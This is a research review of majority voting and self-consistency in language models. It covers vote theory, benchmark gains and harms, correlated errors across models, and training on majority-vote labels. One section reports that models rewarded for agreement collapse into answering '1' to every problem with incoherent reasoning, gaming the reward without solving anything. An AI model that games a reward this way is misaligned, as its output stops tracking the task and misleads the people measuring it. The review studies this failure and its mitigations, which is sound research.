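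The number of chains needed to detect a lead depends on the top two answers' combined share of the votes as well as on the size of the lead. A sharper bound by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan implies that a lead of 35% over 15% takes only about half as many chains to detect as a lead of 60% over 40%, because the difference between the top two vote counts is less noisy when they receive fewer of the votes.

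Voting converges just as fast when the most common answer is wrong. Li and Long (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that the chance of the vote returning the right answer then falls exponentially with the number of chains. They call voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common value in a distribution.

These results assume that the chains are independent, which seems to describe repeated samples from one model well. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions and found that the model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

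But independent samples can still share a mistake. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe the convergence result as an extension of the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In that theorem, a large jury almost always reaches the right verdict if each juror decides independently and is right more than half the time. A language model's chains are independent, but on many questions each one is right no more than half the time. If a model usually makes the same mistake on a question, most of a sample of forty chains will probably repeat it, and the majority vote will be wrong.

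Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate what sampling can fix from what it can't. They treat an answer's share of the votes as the model's confidence in it, and measure the squared distance between this confidence and the truth, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a right answer with probability *p*, the expected error is

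$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-p)^2$$

At *p* = 0.4, five votes give 0.048 + 0.36, and forty give 0.006 + 0.36. The first part comes from having few samples and shrinks as the vote grows. The second comes from the model and stays the same. (This measures confidence, not whether the vote wins. At *p* = 0.6 the second part is still 0.16, although a large vote between two answers would almost always be right.)

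### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested four models, including two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They compared the majority answer from 40 chains with the answer from a single greedy chain. The table includes GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, and StrategyQA, where it is yes or no.

| Model | GSM8K, one chain | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, one chain | StrategyQA, vote |
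|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Accuracy rose in every row. The largest gain on GSM8K was 17.9 points, for both PaLM and the stronger GPT-3 model. Every model gained less on StrategyQA than on GSM8K, as expected if the argument about scattered errors is right, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

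Voting can't help when a model doesn't reliably favor one answer over another, or when it never produces the right one. UL2, the weakest model, is an example of both. When asked whether a coin was heads up after four flips, it scored 50.4% with one chain and 50.5% with the vote. When asked to join the last letters of four words, it scored zero with either method.

A greedy chain is a stronger baseline than a single sampled chain, so voting must first recover the accuracy lost by sampling. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one sampled chain. Voting over five chains raised its accuracy to 24.9%, and voting over ten raised it to 25.3%. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten chains, which usually provide most of the gain.

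Voting also rescued some tasks on which written steps had lowered accuracy. These are PaLM's scores on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another:

| Test | Direct answer | One chain | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |

The vote removed many of the errors that the steps introduced on these tests. Those errors must have varied from chain to chain, because an error that most chains repeat would have survived the vote.

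Sampling seems to produce more useful variation than changing the prompt does. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the solved examples 40 times and took a majority vote of LaMDA's greedy answers, the model scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for a vote over 40 sampled chains.

They also found that the larger the share of chains that agreed with the winning answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, and they suggest using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. A model's chains tend to agree more on easy questions, which it also gets right more often, so this correlation across questions doesn't imply that making the chains agree on a hard question would make their answer correct.

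### Questions that depend on recall

These gains were largest on problems that take several steps to solve. It was less clear whether voting would help with questions that mainly require knowing a fact, since the steps themselves add little there. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects from algebra to world religions. They sorted the subjects into reasoning and recall, using the presence of an equals sign in the questions as a guide. About two thirds of the benchmark counted as recall. These are GPT-4o's scores:

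| Method | Reasoning subjects | Recall subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.45% | 85.56% |
| One chain | 90.38% | 87.12% |
| Vote of 5 | 91.32% | 87.85% |
| Vote of 20 | 91.94% | 88.04% |

Writing out steps added 14.93 points on reasoning and 1.56 on recall. Majority voting over 20 chains added a further 1.56 points on reasoning and 0.92 on recall. These gains are small, but much more even across the two groups than the gains from writing out steps. All the improvements over a single chain were statistically significant on MMLU. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, voting over five chains raised accuracy from 76.76% to 77.67%, and 20 chains did slightly worse than five.

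Voting can help even when a question tests a model's memory. Hoshino and colleagues read some of the chains and found that the model gave different plausible justifications for different answers. For example, one question asked at which stage of planning a program someone would carry out a situation analysis. One chain correctly put it in the first stage, where it helps to set the goals. Another put it in the second, where it informs the detailed plans. As with the page counts and film dates that changed between chains, the model did not always retrieve the same answer, so voting could make a difference.

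They also measured how well agreement predicts correctness. With 20 votes, the correlation between the winning answer's share of the votes and whether it was right was 0.42 on the recall subjects and 0.46 on the reasoning subjects. They take this as confirmation that voting filters out bad chains, but the correlation is only moderate, so many unanimous answers could still be wrong. Errors in the benchmark may also have lowered the correlation. Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 9% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

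### Sharpening the answer distribution directly

Majority voting requires an automatic way to recognize when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two working computer programs are rarely identical, so each may get only one vote. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* replaces vote counting with a change to the probabilities of the answers.

Let *m*(*a*) be the total probability of answer *a* over all the chains that lead to it, which is the quantity that a vote estimates. The method raises these totals to a power α greater than 1 and rescales them:

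$$p_\alpha(a) = \frac{m(a)^\alpha}{\sum_{a'} m(a')^\alpha}$$

Temperature does the same thing to next-token probabilities, but here the operation applies to the probabilities of whole answers. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and the only other answer has 40%, the right one rises to 69.2% at α = 2 and 88.4% at α = 5. As α grows without limit, the method always returns the most probable answer, as majority voting does with unlimited samples. It therefore has the same weakness as voting, and a right answer that starts at 40% falls to 11.6% at α = 5.

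Computing these totals exactly is impossible, so the researchers use an approximation. In the simplest version, the model writes *K* separate chains, stopping each one before its answer, and then writes a single shared answer for all of them. At each position in the answer, the probability of a token is proportional to the product of its probabilities after each of the *K* chains, so a token that is very unlikely after even one chain is unlikely to be chosen. The number of chains serves as α.

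The researchers tested this on MATH-500 and on two sets of programming problems. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with 32 chains for both the vote and the new method:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 84.5% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Majority vote | 93.2% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Marginal sharpening | 92.4% | 87.8% | 34.3% |

Voting did slightly better than sharpening in mathematics, where a program can check whether two expressions are equal. On the programming problems, voting added little and sharpening added more, though the difference on HumanEval+ was only four of its 164 problems. With the two smaller Qwen3 models in the study, sharpening also beat voting on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval+, sharpening won with the 4-billion-parameter model, but the two methods tied when used with the smallest model.

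## When the majority is wrong

Majority voting removes errors that vary from chain to chain, but it reinforces an error that most chains share.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Errors are scattered when different chains make different mistakes, as when one drops a term and another misreads a digit. They are systematic when something leads most chains to the same wrong answer, such as a falsehood learned in training, a plausible but wrong option, or a misreading of the question.

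Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, whether a user who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The question is easy to misread, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. The model recommended walking in all 20 runs at a temperature of 0.7. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also answered a 50-meter version incorrectly.

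Claude's reasons varied. About 70% of all the wrong answers in Jo's study treated the question as one about distance, about 20% added arguments such as saving fuel, and about 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. A vote over such answers returns "walk" no matter how many are counted.

The model had the necessary knowledge. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases, though that question points to the problem. Another prompt made the model write down the situation and the task before recommending anything, and 17 of its 20 answers were correct. It described the task as being about the car in all 17 correct answers and as being about the person in the three wrong ones. A prompt that instead supplied facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway, produced only six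 correct answers out of 20. If these proportions are the true probabilities of a correct answer, taking a majority vote of five answers would raise accuracy from 85% to 97% with the task prompt and lower it from 30% to 16% with the prompt that supplied facts.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks of this sort, each impossible as stated but full of numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the tasks, and eight models scored below 30%. As with the car wash, the models could often supply the missing fact once the researchers removed the distracting task. The researchers deliberately kept items that a strong model had failed, so these rates don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

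Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted systematic errors on ordinary questions. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

The researchers also tested ways of detecting errors without an answer key. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the sampled answers varies. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, it was higher for a scattered error than for a right answer 88% of the time, but higher for a self-consistent error only 46% of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing. This failure was almost guaranteed, since the researchers had selected the self-consistent errors because the samples agreed. A classifier that used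 the model's internal activations didn't depend on agreement, but its score also fell, from 92% for scattered errors to 79% for self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors therefore seem to resemble right answers more than scattered errors do in the model's activations as well.

### How voting can hurt most problems and still raise the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes things worse on GPQA Diamond. The experiment used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 64 samples for each of the 198 problems. Bahuguna formed hypotheses on 47 problems and registered four predictions, with thresholds, before analyzing the other 151. One was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the problems. On the 151 new problems it did so for 60.3% with Qwen and 65.6% with Llama, and the other three predictions also held. These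 are the results for all 198:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one problem | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one problem | 66 points | 70 points |

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 15% of samples and the same wrong answer in most of the others. A single sample is right 15% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right, so voting lowers accuracy on that problem by about 15 points. If the right answer appears in 65% of samples, a vote over many samples is almost always right, and voting raises accuracy by about 35 points. On a benchmark with six problems of the first kind and four of the second, voting raises average accuracy from 35% to about 40%, even though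 it makes a correct answer less likely on six of the ten problems.

A large vote lowers accuracy on almost any problem where the model's most common answer is wrong, unless the model never finds the right one. The share of harmed problems is therefore closely tied to the vote's accuracy. The vote was wrong on about 63% of the problems for Qwen and 69% for Llama, only slightly more than the shares it harmed. For models this weak on a benchmark this hard, a harm rate above half is roughly to be expected. Voting mostly removed the models' chance of getting a problem right by luck, rather than spoiling answers they usually got right.

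Voting also doesn't reliably raise average accuracy. On the 151 new problems, which were harder than the first 47, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting. Llama's score on these problems did improve with voting, but its single-sample accuracy on the whole benchmark was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen is the better test.

### Agreement and token probabilities as warning signs

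If high agreement reliably marked right answers, a user could trust the vote on some questions and ignore it on others. Bahuguna sorted the problems by the share of samples that gave the most common answer:

| Share giving the most common answer | Qwen: problems | Qwen: vote right | Llama: problems | Llama: vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
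| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Agreement measures how strongly a model prefers an answer, and a model can prefer a tempting wrong option as strongly as a right one. GPQA's wrong options are meant to be plausible. Qwen's most agreed-on answers were right much more often than its others, so agreement carried some information, though far too little to justify trusting those answers. But for Llama, agreement carried no information that this test could detect. The 28.6% is ten problems out of 35, so it could easily be the lowest figure in the column by chance. Bahuguna offers no mechanism for the failure and leaves it as an open problem.

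A rule based on agreement was no more accurate than plain voting. It drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise took a majority vote over 64 samples. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always using 64, while the number of samples fell by 37% for Qwen and 29% for Llama. The rule had little room to improve accuracy because it returns a majority answer either way.

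Bahuguna also looked for a warning sign in the token probabilities. Averaging the model's uncertainty over every token didn't work, because a chain was about 600 tokens long and only one of them was the answer, so the average mostly reflected uncertainty about the surrounding prose. In a later version of the paper, Bahuguna therefore used only the answer token, comparing the probability of the letter Qwen wrote with that of the next most likely letter.

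The model was nearly always certain when it chose its answer letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the typical odds in favor of the chosen letter were more than 700 million to one. Bahuguna also registered this prediction and tested it on 69 problems that no earlier analysis had used. The most likely explanation is that the chain has settled the answer before the model writes the letter. This fits the earlier finding that probes can read the answer at every layer once the reasoning steps are present.

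Across the whole benchmark, the odds exceeded about 22,000 to one in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones, so they help slightly in predicting which questions the model gets right. They did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect samples for the same question. A vote chooses between samples for the same question, so the odds would not help it in any simple way. Bahuguna did not build a selection rule on them, and a more complicated rule might still work.

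Because of these results, Bahuguna withdrew the first version's general explanation, that confidence does not track correctness. Based on this test, the explanation appears to hold within a question, but it does not hold across questions. In the third version, Bahuguna also marked three results about a method for estimating the best number of samples as unsupported. In reruns with 20 random seeds, they held up in only 8, 14 and 14 cases, fewer than the 16 Bahuguna had required in advance. The harm rates did not change. An attempt to repeat the experiment on reasoning models failed because their outputs were too long for the budget.

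### What an ideal gate can show

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, used a stricter definition of harm. They compared a vote of five with the greedy answer, and counted a problem as harmed only if the greedy answer was right and the vote was wrong. They tested two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Each model also ran in a compressed version that stores its parameters with 4 bits instead of 16. Four of the eight combinations were:

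| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Vote | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 16-bit, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 16-bit, MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, 16-bit, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

Voting raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. In the last row, the exception, it harmed 14 problems and helped eight. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

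The researchers then imagined an ideal gate, which looks at the answer key and picks whichever of the two answers is right. Writing *g* for greedy accuracy, *y* for the share of problems helped and *h* for the share harmed,

$$\text{vote} = g + y - h, \qquad \text{ideal gate} = g + y$$

so the gate beats voting by exactly *h*. Yang and colleagues report that it won in all 12 of their comparisons (four of which pool the other eight), but it has to win whenever voting harms even one problem. They also treat a 7-point lead that matched the 7% harm rate as confirmation of their measurements, when the two numbers are equal by definition.

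The ideal gate sets a ceiling for any rule that chooses between these two sets of answers, but a rule without the answer key may fall well short of it. An ideal gate would also beat either of two equally good votes that differed by chance on a few problems, so its lead doesn't show that voting is a bad procedure. Each combination was run only once, so some of the measured harm must come from this kind of chance difference. Yang and colleagues built a real gate from the greedy answer's token probabilities and features of the prompt. It skipped 45 to 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of voting's accuracy, but the lower ends of the margins of error were between 76% and 86%.

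Most of the harm came from split votes rather than systematic error. In 80 to 90% of harmed cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes, and in 42 to 67%, the right answer was among the five but lost. Yang and colleagues attribute the harm to the model's most common answer being wrong, but two votes out of five can't establish which answer is the most common. A larger vote might correct some of these cases, as they expect, but they only tested votes of five.

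### Unanimous errors in radiology

Some wrong majority answers are more serious than others. For *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist marked which wrong options in 200 multiple-choice questions were high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly cause harm, delay or major mismanagement.

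In tests on eight models, majority voting, usually over 20 samples, changed no average by more than a percentage point in any of the three settings. Without reference material, for example, average accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. Across all 34 models in the study, answers were nearly as stable when they were dangerous as when they were right. On a scale where 100% means that every sample agrees, stability averaged 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

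Four panels, each made up of three different models, then voted on the answers. The panels were more accurate than the average model, but on average no better than their best member. All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, or 6.5% when the models also received retrieved reference articles. The panels were wrong on about 17% of questions without the articles and 14.5% with them, so between a third and a half of their errors were unanimous. The share was highest for a panel of large models (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1). With the articles, this panel was wrong on 13% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9%.

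Wind and colleagues conclude that many of the high-risk errors were unanimous. The similar size of the two rates doesn't prove this, because some unanimous errors were harmless and some high-risk ones had only two votes. But the overlap can be severe. On one question, all 34 models were wrong without reference material, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option, so no panel drawn from them could have given the right answer.

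Better information did help. When the prompt included a short explanation by a clinician, the average accuracy of the 34 models rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so these gains are an upper limit on what reference material could achieve.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

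A panel can correct a systematic error only if its members don't share it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

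$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Averaging three independent forecasters reduces the variance of the error to 0.33 of a single forecaster's. With a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, the figure is 0.85, so two extra models remove only about 15% of the variance. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, for people as well as models, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

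Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 versions of finance questions, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Their reported ratio of 3.54 counts only the 159 that both models got wrong consistently. Hard questions would cause some of this overlap even if the models reasoned quite differently. A more informative test is whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. By that measure, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

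In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used 46 GPQA questions to test whether models from different developers choose the same wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model favors each wrong option. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the 14 questions both got wrong, and the same as Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12, though the Opus result could be chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, and Ding notes that some of the answer keys may be wrong.

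Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their definition is strict because every sample from both models has to match, and their questions had no fixed options, so there were more ways to be wrong. The Llama model was also five times as large. Adding a second model's activations to their error detector made it better at finding self-consistent errors, so a different model can provide useful evidence even when a simple vote between the two would not.

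Models can also share an error because they read the same false document. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested this by changing figures in the passages that a financial question-answering system used. When all the passages contained a wrong figure, every answer was wrong and none was flagged. Checking the answers against the same passages still left 65% wrong and unflagged, because they contained the same wrong figure. Checking them against an independent source reduced this to 23%. Agreement among samples from DeepSeek-R1-8B fell only slightly, far less than accuracy did.

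### When agreement does predict correctness

On many tasks, answers that agree are more likely to be correct. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's answers across reworded versions of a question. When the answers mostly agreed, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 33.7% when they did not. Consistent answers still accounted for most of the errors, because about nine in ten answers were consistent.

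In Ding's main study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three OpenAI models. The questions came from GPQA, which gives four answer choices, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the majority answer was more likely to be right when more samples agreed on it. The correlations were generally higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), as one would expect if wrong answers scatter more across a thousand possibilities than across four.

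The table below compares the share of wrong majority answers overall with the share among high-agreement questions. High agreement means that at least 75% of samples agree for Bahuguna, and at least 80% for Ding. For Zhang and colleagues, the figures are for individual answers, and high agreement means a score of at least 0.8 on a scale of agreement across rewordings.

| Source and model | Questions | Wrong overall | Wrong at high agreement |
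|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Finance | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Ding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | 37% | 20% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1-mini with steps | GPQA | 42% | 28% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 52% | 48% |
| Bahuguna, Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 63% | 47% |
| Bahuguna, Llama-3-8B | GPQA | 69% | 71% |

High agreement lowers the risk of error in every row but the last, but how far an agreed answer can be trusted depends mostly on the model's overall accuracy. Agreement is also useful only if it varies between questions. GPT-4.1, which Ding tested without a chain-of-thought prompt, reached 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA results, so its agreement did little to separate easy questions from hard ones.

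The samples should also agree on the content of an answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some of the agreement on a letter was therefore a preference for its position. If the options were shuffled between samples, that preference would show up as disagreement about the content.

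Agreement among samples is a better guide to when to stop sampling than to whether the answer is correct. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without changing the error rate, but the majority was still wrong on about 60% of the questions.

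## What happens when agreement itself is the goal

Majority voting uses agreement to choose among answers a model has already given. Agreement can also be the goal of training, if a model is rewarded when its answers to the same question match. Researchers can then test the link between consistency and accuracy directly, by raising consistency and measuring how accuracy changes.

### Training on majority answers

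The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models normally needs an answer key to decide which answers to reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a majority vote. TTRL stands for "test-time reinforcement learning", because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample *N* answers to a question, each with its own chain of thought. Zuo and colleagues used 64.
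2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the rewarded samples more likely.

The updated model then produces the samples for the next round, so the labels can change as training goes on. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, measured as the average accuracy of single answers:

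| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (another mathematics competition) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The other five models in the main comparison improved on all four benchmarks, but each gained least on GPQA Diamond. This may be because its questions have only four options, so wrong answers are more likely to match, though GPQA Diamond also differs from the other three in subject.

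Training of this kind can work at first because the majority answer is often better than a single sample. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the reward does to one question. If the majority answer has probability *p*, a round of training pushes it toward

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous version. In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by a constant. If that constant is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. (Real training steps go only part of the way.) He and colleagues proved that the probability approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely. As with marginal sharpening, it makes no difference whether the answer is right.

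On this account, training could at best make single answers as accurate as the starting model's vote. But after training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers averaged 83.4% on MATH-500, compared with 66.4% for a vote over 64 samples before training. The model must have learned something from some questions that helped it answer others.

### How wrong labels can still teach

Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that two of ten samples give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The label is wrong, but those last seven samples still correctly receive no reward.

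This explains why the figure is high better than it explains how the model learned. Only about 13% of the model's answers were right, so giving every answer a reward of zero would have been correct roughly 87% of the time but taught the model nothing. In the example, both rewarded samples are wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a more convincing explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions, which all share the same parameters. In the Qwen3 models they measured, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label does little damage by itself. If the errors in a batch of *B* questions push in unrelated directions, their sum grows only as √*B*. The useful part of the adjustments, which the questions have in common, grows as *B*, so it outweighs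 the errors when the batch is large enough.

To test this, the researchers altered the rewards in several ways and compared the direction of each update with the direction that true answers would give. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a negative score means a partly opposite one. (Scores can slightly exceed 1 because they are estimates.)

| Reward | Rewards that were wrong | Direction score |
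|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, about 20% of rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, about 30% flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random errors left the direction intact, but the same number of errors following a common rule nearly destroyed it. So training on majority answers can work despite many unrelated mistakes, but not when a misconception affects many questions in the same way.

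Even when each training step went in the right direction, true labels gave better final results than majority labels. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label and tested it on MATH-500. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with true ones. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true ones. Majority labels mostly made single answers match the vote more often, but they also corrected some votes. Of 66 hard problems on which the starting model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as resampling would produce.

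Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the gains may therefore have little to do with the vote.

### Why one fixed answer earns the full reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer and on more questions, using 32 samples for each of the 17,398 mathematics problems in the DAPO collection. Accuracy on separate competition problems at first rose about as fast as it did when training rewarded correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the accuracy that rewarding correct answers eventually produced, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward for agreement jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to problems with incoherent text followed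 by the final answer "1".

The reward explains why. On any question, the average reward is simply the share of samples that give the most common answer:

| What the model does | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer 60% of the time, with scattered errors | 60% | 0.6 |
| Always gives the right answer | 100% | 1 |
| Always answers "1" | Share of problems whose answer is 1 | 1 |

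If all 32 samples are "1", the majority answer is "1" and every sample matches it. The reward doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a model that answers "1" to every question gets the same reward as one that solves every problem correctly. Always answering "1" is also much easier to learn than mathematics. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop on a smaller scale, in which rewarding a popular wrong answer increases its share of the vote in the next round.

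This reward measures only whether repeated answers agree, so a model that always answered "yes" to paired questions would earn it in full. Also rewarding opposite answers to the two questions would not solve the problem, because a model could answer "yes" to every "before" question and "no" to every "after" question without reading the text.

He et al. tested whether better training settings could prevent the collapse. They varied four settings for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the model's confidence instead of its votes also failed, with the model sometimes producing very short answers or repeated text. The timing of the collapse depended heavily on the starting model. With majority labels, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200.

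The number of training questions also mattered. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but consistently saw it with 512 or more. The training compares each sample's reward with the average for its question, so once all the samples agree, that question no longer changes the model. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few questions, the model can reach that point by settling on a separate answer for each, while a steady supply of new questions favors a rule that works for all of them, such as always answering "1".

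A training run can be stable even when the model is learning from wrong answers. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was usually wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was correct, and the model's answers had become increasingly consistent. Its accuracy on other competition problems still improved, which could happen if the errors were specific to the training problems.

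### Ways to delay the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to keep most of the gains, including stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and training on only the easiest third of the problems. The second method prevented a collapse for as long as they ran the training.

They also took all the labels from the starting model and kept them fixed, so always answering "1" earned a reward only where the stored label was 1. Training was stable, and the trained model was about as accurate as with changing labels. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, however, the starting model's labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the useful update.

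*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept a reward based on agreement but stopped the training from directly adjusting the tokens of the final answer. The model could then raise its reward only by changing the reasoning that came before the answer. The full method avoided the collapse and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score over nine benchmarks from 29.5% to 43.3%. Ordinary majority training reached 41.4% at its best point, and training with true answers reached 43.9%.

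Another option is to reward the majority answer only when the vote meets a strict standard of agreement, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) does. This guards against labels that might change if the model sampled again, but not against systematic errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, only outside information can identify such errors.

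### Pricing contradictions between forecasts

Forecasts can't be checked against outcomes until the events happen, so a measure of quality that works before then would be especially useful. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency could be such a measure. They asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers obeyed the rules of probability. The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1.

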